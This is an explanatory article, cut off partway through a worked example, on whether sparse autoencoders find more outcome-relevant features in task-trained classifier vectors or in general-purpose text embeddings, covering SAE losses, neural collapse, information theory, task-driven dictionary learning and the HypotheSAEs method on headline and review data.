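# Task-trained versus general-purpose representations for discovering features with sparse autoencoders

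## What is being compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes a vector from inside a larger model and rebuilds it from many units called features, only a few of which are active on any one input. Researchers use these features to find which properties of a text or an image are associated with an outcome. They first have to choose between vectors from a model trained on that outcome and vectors from a general-purpose model trained without it.

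One concrete question is which properties of a headline raise clicks. For every article, the publisher Upworthy showed different packages of headline and image to randomly assigned viewers and recorded how many picked each one. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) describes 32,487 of these experiments. *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues) reports likely faults in the randomisation of 7,004 tests, 22% of the total. The archive's *About the Archive* page advises against confirmatory use of tests from June 25, 2013 to January 10, 2014, though it also reports that a recheck with the researchers behind six published studies changed no finding materially.

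With data like these, a researcher could train a classifier to pick the headline that got more clicks, then decompose the classifier's internal vectors. Or the researcher could run each headline through a ready-made text-embedding model, which turns a text into a single vector, decompose those embeddings, and only then look for features that correlate with clicks. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) took the embedding route in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, with a method they call HypotheSAEs. They argue that the neurons of a model fine-tuned on the target variable (trained further to predict the outcome) are often hard to interpret. This concerns raw neurons, but an SAE can decompose a classifier's vectors too, as Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) did with a news-topic classifier in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. The question is which route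 finds features that matter more for the outcome.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Write $x$ for the vector to be rebuilt, a list of $d$ numbers. An encoder turns $x$ into $n$ activations $z$, one per feature, and a decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. In the baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give, the two halves are

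$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in the same space as $x$, and the columns form the dictionary. Decoding adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its activation.

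The dictionary usually has more features than the vector has dimensions. Kerrigan and colleagues used 6,144 features for 768-dimensional vectors, with up to 8 features active at a time. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) give the intuition that a whole dataset spans many concepts, but one sentence contains very few. The dictionary can also be smaller, and Movva and colleagues used roughly a thousand features for 1,536-dimensional embeddings because they wanted the concepts of one domain rather than of all language.

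Training has to balance two demands, a good reconstruction and few active features. The older recipe puts both into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the activations times a price $\lambda$. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent would get no signal from it. The newer recipe drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations:

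$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2.$$

A small example shows both. Let $x = (3.2,\ 4.1)$, set all offsets to zero, and give the dictionary three directions of length one: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6,\ 0.8)$. Suppose the encoder computes the inner product of $x$ with each direction, which gives 3.2, 4.1 and 5.2. With $k = 1$, only the largest, 5.2, is kept. The reconstruction is $5.2 \times (0.6,\ 0.8) = (3.12,\ 4.16)$, and the squared error is 0.01.

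Under the L1 loss with $\lambda = 0.1$, the code $(3.2,\ 4.1,\ 0)$ rebuilds $x$ perfectly, so its total loss is its penalty of 0.73. The code $(0,\ 0,\ 5.2)$ has an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.52, for a total of 0.53. The second code therefore has the lower loss, because using one active feature instead of two reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error.

The L1 penalty causes two problems in this example. First, if the third direction could grow to $(6, 8)$, an activation of 0.52 would give the same reconstruction with a tenth of the penalty and no gain in sparsity. This is why SAE training usually fixes the length of each direction at one. Second, with the other two features held at zero, the activation that minimizes the total loss is 5.15, slightly below the 5.2 that fits best. Barez and colleagues call this shrinkage, and they report that the L1 version now serves mainly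 as a baseline. Keeping the top $k$ activations avoids shrinkage and lets the researcher set the number of active features directly. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature and zeroes any activation below it. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU.

Neither loss includes the click rate. This kind of SAE learns directions that help it reconstruct its input vectors, so it is unlikely to learn a feature for a property that those vectors barely encode, however much that property matters to readers. A low loss is also weak evidence that the SAE has found meaningful structure. In an extreme case described by Gao and colleagues, an infinitely wide SAE with one active feature could assign every possible vector its own direction and reconstruct everything perfectly without revealing any structure.

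### Four steps, three places for the objective

Both routes have the same four steps. The researcher obtains vectors, learns a dictionary from them, selects the features that relate to the outcome, and describes those features in words. Movva and colleagues count only the last three because they start with ready-made vectors.

An embedding model gives one vector per text, while a language model, or a classifier built on one, gives a vector per token (a word or piece of a word). With token vectors, the researcher also needs a rule for combining token-level results into one result for the whole text. Kerrigan and colleagues count a feature as active on an article if at least one token activates it.

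Selection is usually a regression. Put the activations in a matrix $Z$ with a row for each text and a column for each feature, let $y$ be the target variable for the $N$ texts, and solve

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert \beta \rVert_1.$$

This L1 penalty applies to the regression coefficients $\beta$ and is separate from the one in the SAE's loss. It drives most coefficients to exactly zero, and the features with nonzero coefficients are selected. Other statistical models can also select features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) uses one that conditions the selection on other variables, which for headlines might include the article's topic. Kerrigan and colleagues skip the regression and rank features by, for example, how often their classifier predicts "Sports" or is wrong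 on the articles that activate them. This lets them select on the classifier's output, whereas Movva and colleagues select on the outcome itself.

In the last step, a language model compares texts that activate a feature strongly with texts that activate it weakly or not at all, and proposes what sets them apart. Peng and colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a number the SAE computes, from a concept, which is a property a person can state, such as "asks the reader a question". The SAE provides only the number, and the concept is a guess about what it represents. Once the guess is in words, a researcher can check new texts for the concept directly, without computing activations.

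The objective can enter at any of the first three steps, and this makes "task-aligned" a slippery phrase. It might mean that the model learned the task, that the dictionary comes from the task's own texts, or merely that somebody picked features with a regression on the labels. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, pull these apart with three designs for detecting AI-written text, all built on the language model Gemma-2-2B:

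| Design | Model that supplies the vectors | Dictionary | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE-SAE | pretrained only | learned from general text | regression on the labels |
| FT-SAE | pretrained only | trained further on the task's texts | regression on the labels |
| FT-MODEL+SAE | fine-tuned to detect AI text | trained further on the task's texts | regression on the labels |

The selection column is the same for every design. Even the most general-purpose design uses the labels, because without them nobody could tell which of many thousands of features to look at. In the dictionary column, "in-domain" means that the SAE was trained on the task's texts, without their labels. HypotheSAEs uses general-purpose embeddings, but it belongs with FT-SAE in this column because its dictionary is trained on the dataset under study. Comparing HypotheSAEs with an SAE downloaded for some classifier would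 change both the model and the dictionary, so the result could not be attributed to either one.

### Four meanings of "relevant"

The word "relevant" is at least as ambiguous as "task-aligned". Someone who calls a feature relevant to clicks may mean that it predicts them, that a click classifier relies on it, that its link to clicks holds on new data, or that a researcher can learn something about readers from it. In practice, a feature can meet some of these criteria and not others.

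Prediction is the easiest to check because it needs only activations and labels. Dugan and colleagues found a feature for double colons after bold section headings in academic peer reviews. It was active in 11 human-written reviews and in more than 54,000 written by the language model GPT-4o, so it predicts authorship very well in that dataset. Showing that a feature predicts clicks does not show that it raises them, even with randomised data like Upworthy's. The trial randomised whole packages, so it shows which package drew more clicks. Headlines that ask a question may also be shorter or vaguer than their rivals, and the trial did not randomise those properties separately.

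A correlation cannot show whether a classifier uses a feature. The older literature on probing discusses this problem at length. A probe is a small classifier that reads some property off a model's internal vectors. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) names as a main limitation of the approach that a successful probe does not show that the model's own predictions involve the property. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this involvement by deleting information from a language model's vectors. Deleting information about grammatical dependencies lowered the model's accuracy at predicting words by 87 points. Phrase markers played no part in the model's word predictions, although a probe's results would have suggested that they did.

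*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) bears even more directly on the task-trained route. Its models learned to encode properties that their task did not require, and probes could recover a property well above chance even when it was distributed as random noise. A feature found in a click classifier therefore does not necessarily affect that classifier's predictions. This problem hardly arises on the embedding route, because there is no click classifier until the researcher fits the final regression, which uses the selected features by construction.

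A feature can pass both of these tests and still fail on new data. The double-colon feature is a likely example. Deleting it noticeably shifts the detector's score, so the detector does use it, but the double colons might well disappear if the prompt asked for plain text. A cue that predicts the label in one dataset but not more widely is a shortcut. Dugan and colleagues take their trained detectors' near-perfect performance on these reviews as a sign of confounds in the dataset. They are still reluctant to discard every formatting feature, because a quirk that AI-written text shows across contexts would be legitimate evidence. Whether a feature holds up may also depend on where the new data comes from. Of the 20 headline properties that HypotheSAEs proposed, 15 stayed significant on held-out headlines, but those headlines also came from Upworthy, and another site's readers might behave differently.

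A social scientist probably wants a discovered feature to help explain an outcome as well as predict it. On restaurant reviews from Yelp, Movva and colleagues compared their method with HypoGeniC, which asks a language model to propose hypotheses directly. HypoGeniC's hypotheses explained slightly more of the variation in star ratings on held-out reviews (78% against 76%). But one of its most predictive hypotheses was that the review "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which is close to a paraphrase of a low rating and would teach a restaurant owner nothing. Mentions of food poisoning or dishonest business practices help explain why people are unhappy.

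Which of these meanings matters depends on what the researcher is trying to understand. Peng and colleagues distinguish using SAEs to understand language models from using them to understand the world. A shortcut is a useful finding for someone auditing a click classifier, who wants to know what the classifier relies on, but a nuisance for someone studying readers.

### The measures

Four measures recur in the comparisons:

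- AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positive items that get flagged).
- The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is the share of positives caught when the threshold lets through only a set share of negatives, such as 5%.
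- Description fidelity is how well a feature's verbal description predicts when the feature is active.

Individually, the 15 significant headline properties have AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58. All 20 proposals together reach 0.69. "Asks a question directly to the reader", which is associated with fewer clicks, has an AUC of 0.53. This association may be useful to someone who writes headlines, but the property alone is barely better than chance at predicting clicks.

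A detector with a high AUC can still perform poorly when false alarms must be rare. In Dugan and colleagues' tests, Binoculars, an off-the-shelf detector, has an AUC of 0.957 on GPT-4o's peer reviews but catches only 34.5% of them when limited to wrongly flagging at most 1% of human reviews.

Fidelity scores can't be compared directly across papers because papers define them differently. Movva and colleagues compute an F1 between the description and the feature. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), one of the first applications of SAEs to text embeddings, reports an F1 and also the correlation between a language model's confidence that a feature will be active and whether it is. Dugan and colleagues have a language model rank texts by expected activation, then correlate that ranking with the ranking by actual activation. A description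 that is too broad can also score highly. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly, although it also covers every other use of the word.

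## How training on a task changes what an SAE can find

An SAE's loss doesn't include the outcome, so a feature for some property of a text lowers the loss only by reducing squared error. The size of that reduction depends on how often the property occurs and how far it moves the model's vector. Training a model on the outcome changes how far each property moves the vector, which is the main reason to expect more relevant features from task-trained vectors. The main objection is that these changes can also bring texts with the same label so close together that their vectors no longer reflect the reasons for the label.

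### The variance argument

Suppose two properties occur independently, each in 10% of texts, and move the vector along perpendicular directions. Only one property affects the outcome. A property of scale $a$ adds $a$ to the coordinate along its direction when it is present, and nothing otherwise.

If the dictionary has no feature for the property, the best constant guess for that coordinate is its average, $0.1a$, which the decoder's offset can supply. The guess is wrong by $0.9a$ on a tenth of the texts and by $0.1a$ on the rest, so the mean squared error is

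$$0.1\,(0.9a)^2 + 0.9\,(0.1a)^2 = 0.09a^2.$$

This is the variance of the coordinate. Because the two directions are perpendicular, the costs of leaving out each property simply add up.

| | Scale of task property | Cost of omitting it | Scale of irrelevant property | Cost of omitting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before task training | 1 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.81 |
| After task training | 3 | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0.0225 |

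With room for only one feature, an SAE trained on the first set of vectors keeps the irrelevant property, with a loss of 0.09. When trained with the same objective on the second set, it keeps the task property, with a loss of 0.0225.

This is an extreme case, since real dictionaries have room for hundreds or thousands of features. But an SAE can miss a property with a small scale even when its dictionary has a direction for it. If a text has both properties and the SAE keeps only the largest activation, it keeps the one for the property with the larger scale. If a text has only one property, of scale $a$, the L1 loss shrinks its activation to $a - \lambda/2$, or to zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 2.4$, the first row's irrelevant property gets an activation of 1.8 and its task property gets none.

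Rarity has a similar effect. Omitting a property of scale $a$ that occurs in a fraction $p$ of texts adds $p(1-p)a^2$ to the reconstruction error. A property found in 1% of texts needs a scale of about 5 to add as much error as a property of scale 1 found in half of them. Food poisoning, for example, probably comes up in few restaurant reviews, even if it matters a lot to the people who mention it.

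Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, warn that the squared-error objective of SAEs favours high-variance features and may neglect others that play an important role in a model's computations. They draw this as an implication of their results, and their own demonstration uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. They took a network that had learned two properties perfectly and kept only the top two components of its vectors. One property could still be read perfectly, but accuracy on the other stayed at chance until they kept at least four components.

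### Which properties training strengthens

The numbers in the table are based on the assumption that task training enlarges the relevant property and shrinks the irrelevant one. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested a similar assumption on artificial images whose colour, shape and texture varied independently. They trained image networks to classify one of the three properties, froze them, and fitted linear decoders to see which properties they could read from the upper layers. The property a network learned to classify became easier to decode than in an untrained network, unless decoding accuracy was already at its ceiling. The other properties became harder to decode, but accuracy stayed above chance. In AlexNet, one of the two architectures, these other properties were easiest to decode at the last convolutional layer and got harder to decode in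 the layers after it.

This supports the direction of the change in the worked example but not its size. A decoder trained with labels can read a property from a coordinate with very little variance, but an SAE might well skip that coordinate.

A second result is less favourable to task-trained representations. When two properties predicted the label equally well, the networks represented one much more strongly than the other. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, while shape was less decodable in some layers than it had been before training. The more strongly represented property was the one that had been easier to decode from the untrained network. In some cases, an easy but less reliable property suppressed a harder, more reliable one. If a headline's length and some subtler quality of its wording both predicted clicks,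 training could strengthen the representation of length at the expense of the wording, and the SAE might find only length, the less interesting of the two.

In those experiments, the properties competed to predict a single label. The 2024 experiments removed this competition by giving each property its own output. In the simplest case, Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network on lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard property was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network predicted both perfectly on a held-out test set, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in the layer just before the output. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the shares as over 50% for the easy property and around 5% for the hard one.

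The network also used the hard property's direction. Moving the vectors along it flipped the network's answers about the hard property without changing its answers about the easy one, and this took a smaller shift than flipping the answers about the easy property. The two properties therefore mattered equally to the model's outputs but differed about tenfold in variance, which is what a reconstruction loss responds to. Task training can raise the variance of relevant properties without giving the most relevant ones the most variance.

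Several things contribute to the gap. Properties that a network learns earlier tend to explain more variance, and so do more common ones. A property present in half the training data explained more than an equally difficult one present in a tenth of it. When the researchers trained the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close. The order of learning may matter for fine-tuning, because a pretrained model has already learned its general-purpose properties before it trains on the task. Those properties could still dominate the vectors even if the model learns the task well.

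Part of the remaining gap arises because a complicated property can be encoded in more ways than a simple one. "Exactly one of A and B" can be built from "A without B" and "B without A", or from "A or B" and "not both". Lampinen and colleagues (2025) explain that these encodings discard different information, and that spreading a computation over several of them reduces the share of variance that belongs to the property itself. An SAE might therefore find the parts of a relevant property without ever producing a single feature for the whole.

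These biases are common but not universal. Residual networks that classified single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Combining dropout (randomly switching off units during training) with the optimizer Adam could produce a slight preference for properties that are harder to learn. All these results come from small networks and controlled data, so they don't show how large the effect is in a fine-tuned language model. The later studies of real classifiers address that question.

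More recently, Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, tested how much information networks keep about a property their task doesn't require. They joined two digit images side by side, trained networks to recognise the left digit, then retrained only the output layer to recognise the right one. When the two digits were unrelated, a fully connected network reached about 49% accuracy on pairs of handwritten digits, compared with 10% for guessing, even though its weights from the right half of the image had started at zero. With a handwritten digit on the left and a digit from a street photograph on the right, it reached only about 20%. Networks with ordinary random starting weights did about as well. So networks often keep irrelevant information, but how much depends on the data, and the result again concerns what a decoder trained with labels can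 read.

Fine-tuning can also add features that the pretrained model lacked. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) analyses a network that has already learned $m$ features and has to learn one more from new data. The new unit starts at a very small scale, and the output weights adapt much faster than the hidden ones. In the limit, only the new unit's direction changes. The number of examples needed is proportional to the input dimension $d$ and does not depend on $m$. The same number is not enough for a network that starts from random weights.

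This is a stronger version of the variance argument, because a property missing from the general-purpose vectors has no variance there for an SAE to find. However, the proof assumes random Gaussian inputs, orthogonal features, and a new task that still uses all $m$ old features, so it does not show that fine-tuning preserves features the new task does not use. Boursier and Flammarion also note that updating all layers at the same rate can substantially change the pretrained features.

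### When several causes share a label

A classifier trained to separate low-rated restaurant reviews from the rest should make the same prediction for a low-rated review about food poisoning as for one about dishonest billing. It can therefore give both reviews the same vector without losing accuracy. If it does, no SAE can separate the two complaints, whatever the size of its dictionary, because its encoder computes activations from the vector alone.

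Mohamud and Brink illustrate the mechanism with a small linear network. The label depends equally on several input properties, and the network's single hidden unit holds a weighted sum of its inputs. The sum can predict the label well, but many combinations of properties give the same sum, so the combination cannot be recovered from it. Merging can also include properties that don't affect the label. In the two-property version, only the first property affects the label. When the two were uncorrelated, the unit put all its weight on the first, but as their correlation approached one, the weights approached equality.

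Partial merging can also cause trouble for an SAE. Suppose that task training represents food-poisoning reviews as $(3,\ 0.2)$, billing reviews as $(3,\ {-0.2})$, and all other reviews as $(0, 0)$. Each complaint occurs in 10% of reviews, and the two never occur together. An SAE can reconstruct both kinds of complaint as $(3, 0)$ with one feature along the first axis. The squared error is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ on the 20% of reviews that contain either complaint, or 0.008 averaged over all reviews.

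We can add the irrelevant property from the worked example in a third dimension, at its shrunken scale of 0.5. An SAE with two features, both of which may be active at once, could use them to tell the two complaints apart, but it would then have to leave out the irrelevant property, for a loss of 0.0225. It could instead use one feature for both complaints and the other for the irrelevant property, for a loss of 0.008. Reconstruction loss favors the second dictionary, although the first would be far more useful to the restaurant's owner. The variance argument now counts against the task-trained model, because training has made the shared consequence large and the difference between its causes small.

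Merging the two complaints into one feature doesn't make predictions less accurate, because either complaint predicts a low rating. For an audit of the classifier, the merged feature may even accurately describe how the classifier works. But a researcher who wants to know why customers are unhappy loses the distinction between the complaints.

A general-purpose model might also merge complaints about food poisoning and inflated bills, for instance if it represents little beyond a review's tone. But its training does not reward it for treating them alike just because they lead to the same rating. A model trained to predict words, for example, has to distinguish them because different words are likely to follow.

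### Neural collapse

In the limiting case of merging, only the label is left. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found image classifiers approaching this state. They trained three types of network on seven datasets and continued long after the networks stopped making mistakes on the training images. They then measured the spread of the vectors in the last layer before the output.

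Let $\mu_c$ be the average vector of class $c$ and $\mu_G$ the average over all training images. The total covariance splits into a part within classes and a part between them:

$$\Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B.$$

As training continued, the within-class part became negligible relative to the between-class part, so that each image's vector approached its class average. Measured from $\mu_G$, the $C$ class averages approached equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine between any two of

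$$-\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

Papyan and colleagues call this process neural collapse. The output layer's weights also lined up with the class averages, and the classifier ended up picking the class with the nearest average.

The classes in these experiments were the same size, so the centred averages sum to zero. Each average is therefore determined by the others, and together they span at most $C-1$ dimensions. Because the angles between them are equal, they span exactly $C-1$. With three classes, the averages form an equilateral triangle around $\mu_G$, and with two, they sit at opposite ends of a line through it.

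An SAE can reconstruct fully collapsed vectors exactly with one feature per class. In this solution, the offset is $\mu_G$, and each feature's direction points from $\mu_G$ to its class's average. If the averages lie at a distance $r$ from $\mu_G$, an example's inner product is $r$ with its own class's direction and $-r/(C-1)$ with every other direction. Keeping only the largest activation therefore gives zero loss, and each feature is active on only one class.

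A larger dictionary would not help, because there are only $C$ distinct activation vectors, one for each class. The SAE has only recovered the label. With a classifier of winning and losing headlines, it would find a feature for winning headlines. This feature would have a perfect AUC on the training data, but a language model asked to describe it would be comparing winners with losers, which a researcher could have asked for without an SAE.

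Real fine-tuned models may stop well short of full neural collapse. Papyan and colleagues trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data, whereas fine-tuning a language model often takes only a few. But stopping early protects only partly, because collapse is a matter of degree and its signs appear even before the training error reaches zero, as *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) points out. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), later work has linked collapse to conditions including the training loss, the optimization dynamics and the network's surplus of parameters.

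The choice of layer also affects what an SAE can find. Neural collapse is defined for the last layer before the output, and the decoding results from AlexNet suggest that earlier layers retain more of what the task does not use. An SAE on a middle layer may still separate food poisoning from billing when the last layer has merged them. However, task training may also have strengthened the task's properties less in the middle layer, so using that layer gives up some of the benefit of task training.

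Complete collapse leaves more dimensions when there are more classes, from one dimension with two classes to 999 with a thousand. The vector must be large enough, since 768 dimensions can hold the equal-angle arrangement for at most 769 classes. More importantly, finer labels preserve finer distinctions. A model trained to name the type of complaint could not merge food poisoning with billing and still label both correctly. The result does not apply directly to outcomes without classes, such as a click rate, although causes with the same effect on a number can still merge.

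Texts that the classifier did not train on may also retain more variation. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports an image network whose vectors collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. It is therefore sensible to learn the dictionary from held-out texts, though some of the extra variation could reflect the model's uncertainty about the label rather than information about causes. The same paper describes settings in which more collapse on the training data accompanied worse performance on test data and new tasks. Papyan and colleagues had found an overall benefit, with test accuracy rising by a median of 0.35 percentage points between the first error-free training pass and the last, though two of their three networks lost accuracy on ImageNet, their hardest dataset.

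### What the data-processing inequality settles

Information theory seems to offer a quick verdict against task training, since a model cannot add information that its input lacks. Write $X$ for the text, $H$ for the vector that a trained model computes from it, $Z$ for the SAE's activations and $Y$ for the outcome. The mutual information $I(Y; H)$ measures how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The data-processing inequality, a textbook result, gives

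$$I(Y; Z) \le I(Y; H) \le I(Y; X).$$

Whenever the model's only input is the text and the SAE's only input is the vector, training cannot make a headline's vector more informative about clicks than the headline itself, and the SAE cannot recover information the vector has lost.

But the inequality compares each vector with its own input, so it does not apply between a task-trained vector and a general-purpose one, because neither is normally computed from the other. A general-purpose embedding can lack information that is necessary for the task. For example, an embedding model trained to place texts on the same topic close together might discard most of the punctuation, and an SAE could not then find a feature for double colons in its embeddings. A fine-tuned model takes the original text as input, so it could keep that information.

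If the researcher freezes the embedding model and trains a few extra layers on top of it, those layers compute the task-trained vector from the general-purpose one, so the task-trained vector cannot contain more information about the outcome. Any advantage it has must come from making that information easier to use.

Training on the task can help a lot when the outcome depends on a combination of properties. Let A and B be two independent properties, each present in a random half of texts, and suppose that readers click if exactly one of them is present. A vector with one coordinate for A and another for B determines the outcome, so it carries one bit of information about clicks. Yet neither property is correlated with clicks, and a linear regression on the two would give both a coefficient of zero. If an SAE found just these two features, the selection step would reject both. A task-trained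 network could compute "exactly one of A and B" and store it in a single coordinate. That coordinate carries the same one bit, but a regression would give it a nonzero coefficient.

The inequality also has nothing to say about whether causes remain distinguishable, because it counts information about the outcome only. Let $K$ stand for the cause of a low rating. If the vectors have collapsed completely onto the correct labels, the label determines the vector, and therefore

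$$I(K; H \mid Y) = 0.$$

The vector contains no information about why the customer gave the rating beyond what the rating itself provides. It can still have the highest possible $I(Y; H)$, because that quantity measures only information about the label.

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training removes irrelevant information. Hermann and Lampinen cite the theory that deep networks compress it away as they learn, and a later challenge to the theory's generality. Using decoders, they found that training suppressed irrelevant properties without fully removing them.

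### The older dispute over dictionaries

Image-processing researchers debated much the same choice before anyone applied SAEs to language models. They learned dictionaries from image patches and asked whether labels should help shape the dictionaries. *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* (Mairal, Bach and Ponce, 2010) compares the two options.

In the unsupervised version, $D$ is the dictionary and $\alpha$ the sparse code for an image $x$. Leaving out an optional term that keeps the solution stable, the loss for one image is

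$$\ell_u(x, D) = \min_\alpha\ \tfrac12\lVert x - D\alpha\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1\lVert\alpha\rVert_1,$$

and training looks for the $D$ with the lowest average loss. This is close to the L1 loss of an SAE, except that an optimizer works out a new code for every image instead of using a trained encoder. Call the best code $\alpha^\star(x, D)$. The task-driven version feeds it to a classifier with weights $W$ and trains the dictionary and the classifier together on the prediction loss $\ell_s$:

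$$\min_{D,\,W}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_s(y, W, \alpha^\star(x, D))\big] + \tfrac{\nu}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2.$$

The last term keeps the weights small. Reconstruction still determines the code for a given dictionary, but training now changes the dictionary to improve the predictions. Mairal and colleagues started training from an unsupervised dictionary because the task-driven problem can give poor results from a bad starting point.

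On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the labels made a large difference:

| Dictionary elements | Test error, unsupervised | Test error, task-driven |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.27% | 0.96% |
| 100 | 3.92% | 0.73% |
| 200 | 2.95% | 0.57% |
| 300 | 2.36% | 0.54% |

The task-driven dictionary with 50 elements beat the unsupervised one with 300. The variance argument predicts this, because a dictionary built for reconstruction uses part of its capacity on strokes that don't help to tell digits apart. Mairal and colleagues likewise note that a classifier does not always need perfect reconstruction, as long as the code captures the features that separate the classes.

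The gain was much smaller on a harder problem, distinguishing small patches of paintings by Pieter Bruegel the Elder from patches of imitations. The task-driven method classified 54.0% of patches correctly and the unsupervised method 51.9%, each plus or minus about two percentage points. *Multimodal Task-Driven Dictionary Learning for Image Classification* (2015) nevertheless describes the task-driven form as superior, based on earlier work.

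These experiments measured prediction, so they support only one of the meanings of "relevant". They do not test whether a person could say what a dictionary element stands for, or whether two ways of writing a 7 end up with separate elements. The purely task-driven objective gives no direct reason to keep such variants apart. Mairal and colleagues also propose a mixture that brings the reconstruction loss back in:

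$$\min_{D,\,W}\ (1-\mu)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_s(y, W, \alpha^\star(x, D))\big] + \mu\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_u(x, D)\big] + \tfrac{\nu}{2}\lVert W\rVert_F^2.$$

The parameter $\mu$ was introduced to make use of unlabelled images, but it also controls how much information the dictionary must preserve beyond what predicts the label. Later methods that train SAEs with labels involve the same trade-off between predicting the label and preserving other information.

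In these experiments, the labels changed the dictionary but not the pixels, so a researcher who suspected that the dictionary had merged two causes could learn another one from the same images. Fine-tuning differs in that it changes the vectors the dictionary is learned from. If it merges two causes in those vectors, a new dictionary won't separate them, and the researcher has to go back to an earlier layer or use a different model.

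## Features from general-purpose embeddings

A researcher who suspects that task training has merged two causes can instead start from embeddings produced by a model that was never trained on the outcome. HypotheSAEs, the method of Movva and colleagues, starts from such embeddings and uses the outcome almost exclusively in the later steps.

### How HypotheSAEs works

For each dataset, Movva and colleagues embed the texts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and train a new top-k SAE on the embeddings. The SAE for restaurant reviews has 1,024 features, of which 32 can be active at once, and the one for speeches in the US Congress has 4,096 with the same limit. For headlines, they use two small SAEs together, one with 256 features and one with 32.

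A dictionary's size determines how specific its features are. A tiny dictionary for restaurant reviews might have one feature for any mention of price. A dictionary twice that size might have one feature for high prices and another for low prices. A very large dictionary might have a feature for cheap cocktails during happy hour but none for prices in general. This is the reason for using two sizes at once.

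The SAE's loss doesn't use the outcome labels, but the labels still play a small role in selecting the SAE. Movva and colleagues choose the dictionary size and the number of active features by checking which setting best predicts the outcome on validation texts.

The L1 regression described earlier selects the features, with the penalty adjusted until exactly 20 coefficients are nonzero. Each example in the headline data is a pair of headlines for the same article, so the regression uses the difference between their activations.

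GPT-4o then describes each selected feature. By default, it gets ten texts from the top tenth of the feature's positive activations and ten from the bottom tenth. Texts that barely activate a feature are harder to tell from the strong examples than texts that don't activate it at all, so using them makes the descriptions more precise. GPT-4o writes three candidate descriptions, a smaller model checks each against 200 texts, and the one with the highest F1 is kept. Choosing how strongly the examples should activate the feature requires judgement. On a small set of Wikipedia articles, examples from only the top tenth led to descriptions that were too narrow, such as "articles about Napoleon" for features that were active on European leaders more generally.

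The smaller model then marks which held-out texts fit each description, and a regression on these marks tests whether the descriptions predict the outcome.

### How much a description can lose

Selection looks for features that predict the outcome, but the hypothesis is the description. Movva and colleagues prove a bound on how much predictive power can disappear between the two. Let $Z$ be 1 if a feature is active on a text and 0 otherwise, let $\hat{Z}$ be 1 if the description fits the text, and let the outcome $Y$ lie between 0 and 1. The separation score of the feature is

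$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|,$$

and $S(\hat{Z})$ is the same quantity for the description. Precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the feature, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the description. Then

$$S(\hat{Z}) \ge S(Z) - \delta, \qquad \delta = \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision},\ \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\ \Pr[Z=0])}.$$

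Take 1,000 headlines and count as winners those that beat their rival. The feature is active on 100 headlines, the description fits 100, and 90 are in both groups:

| Headlines | Number | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Active and fitting the description | 90 | 60 |
| Active only | 10 | 10 |
| Fitting the description only | 10 | 0 |
| Neither | 890 | 360 |

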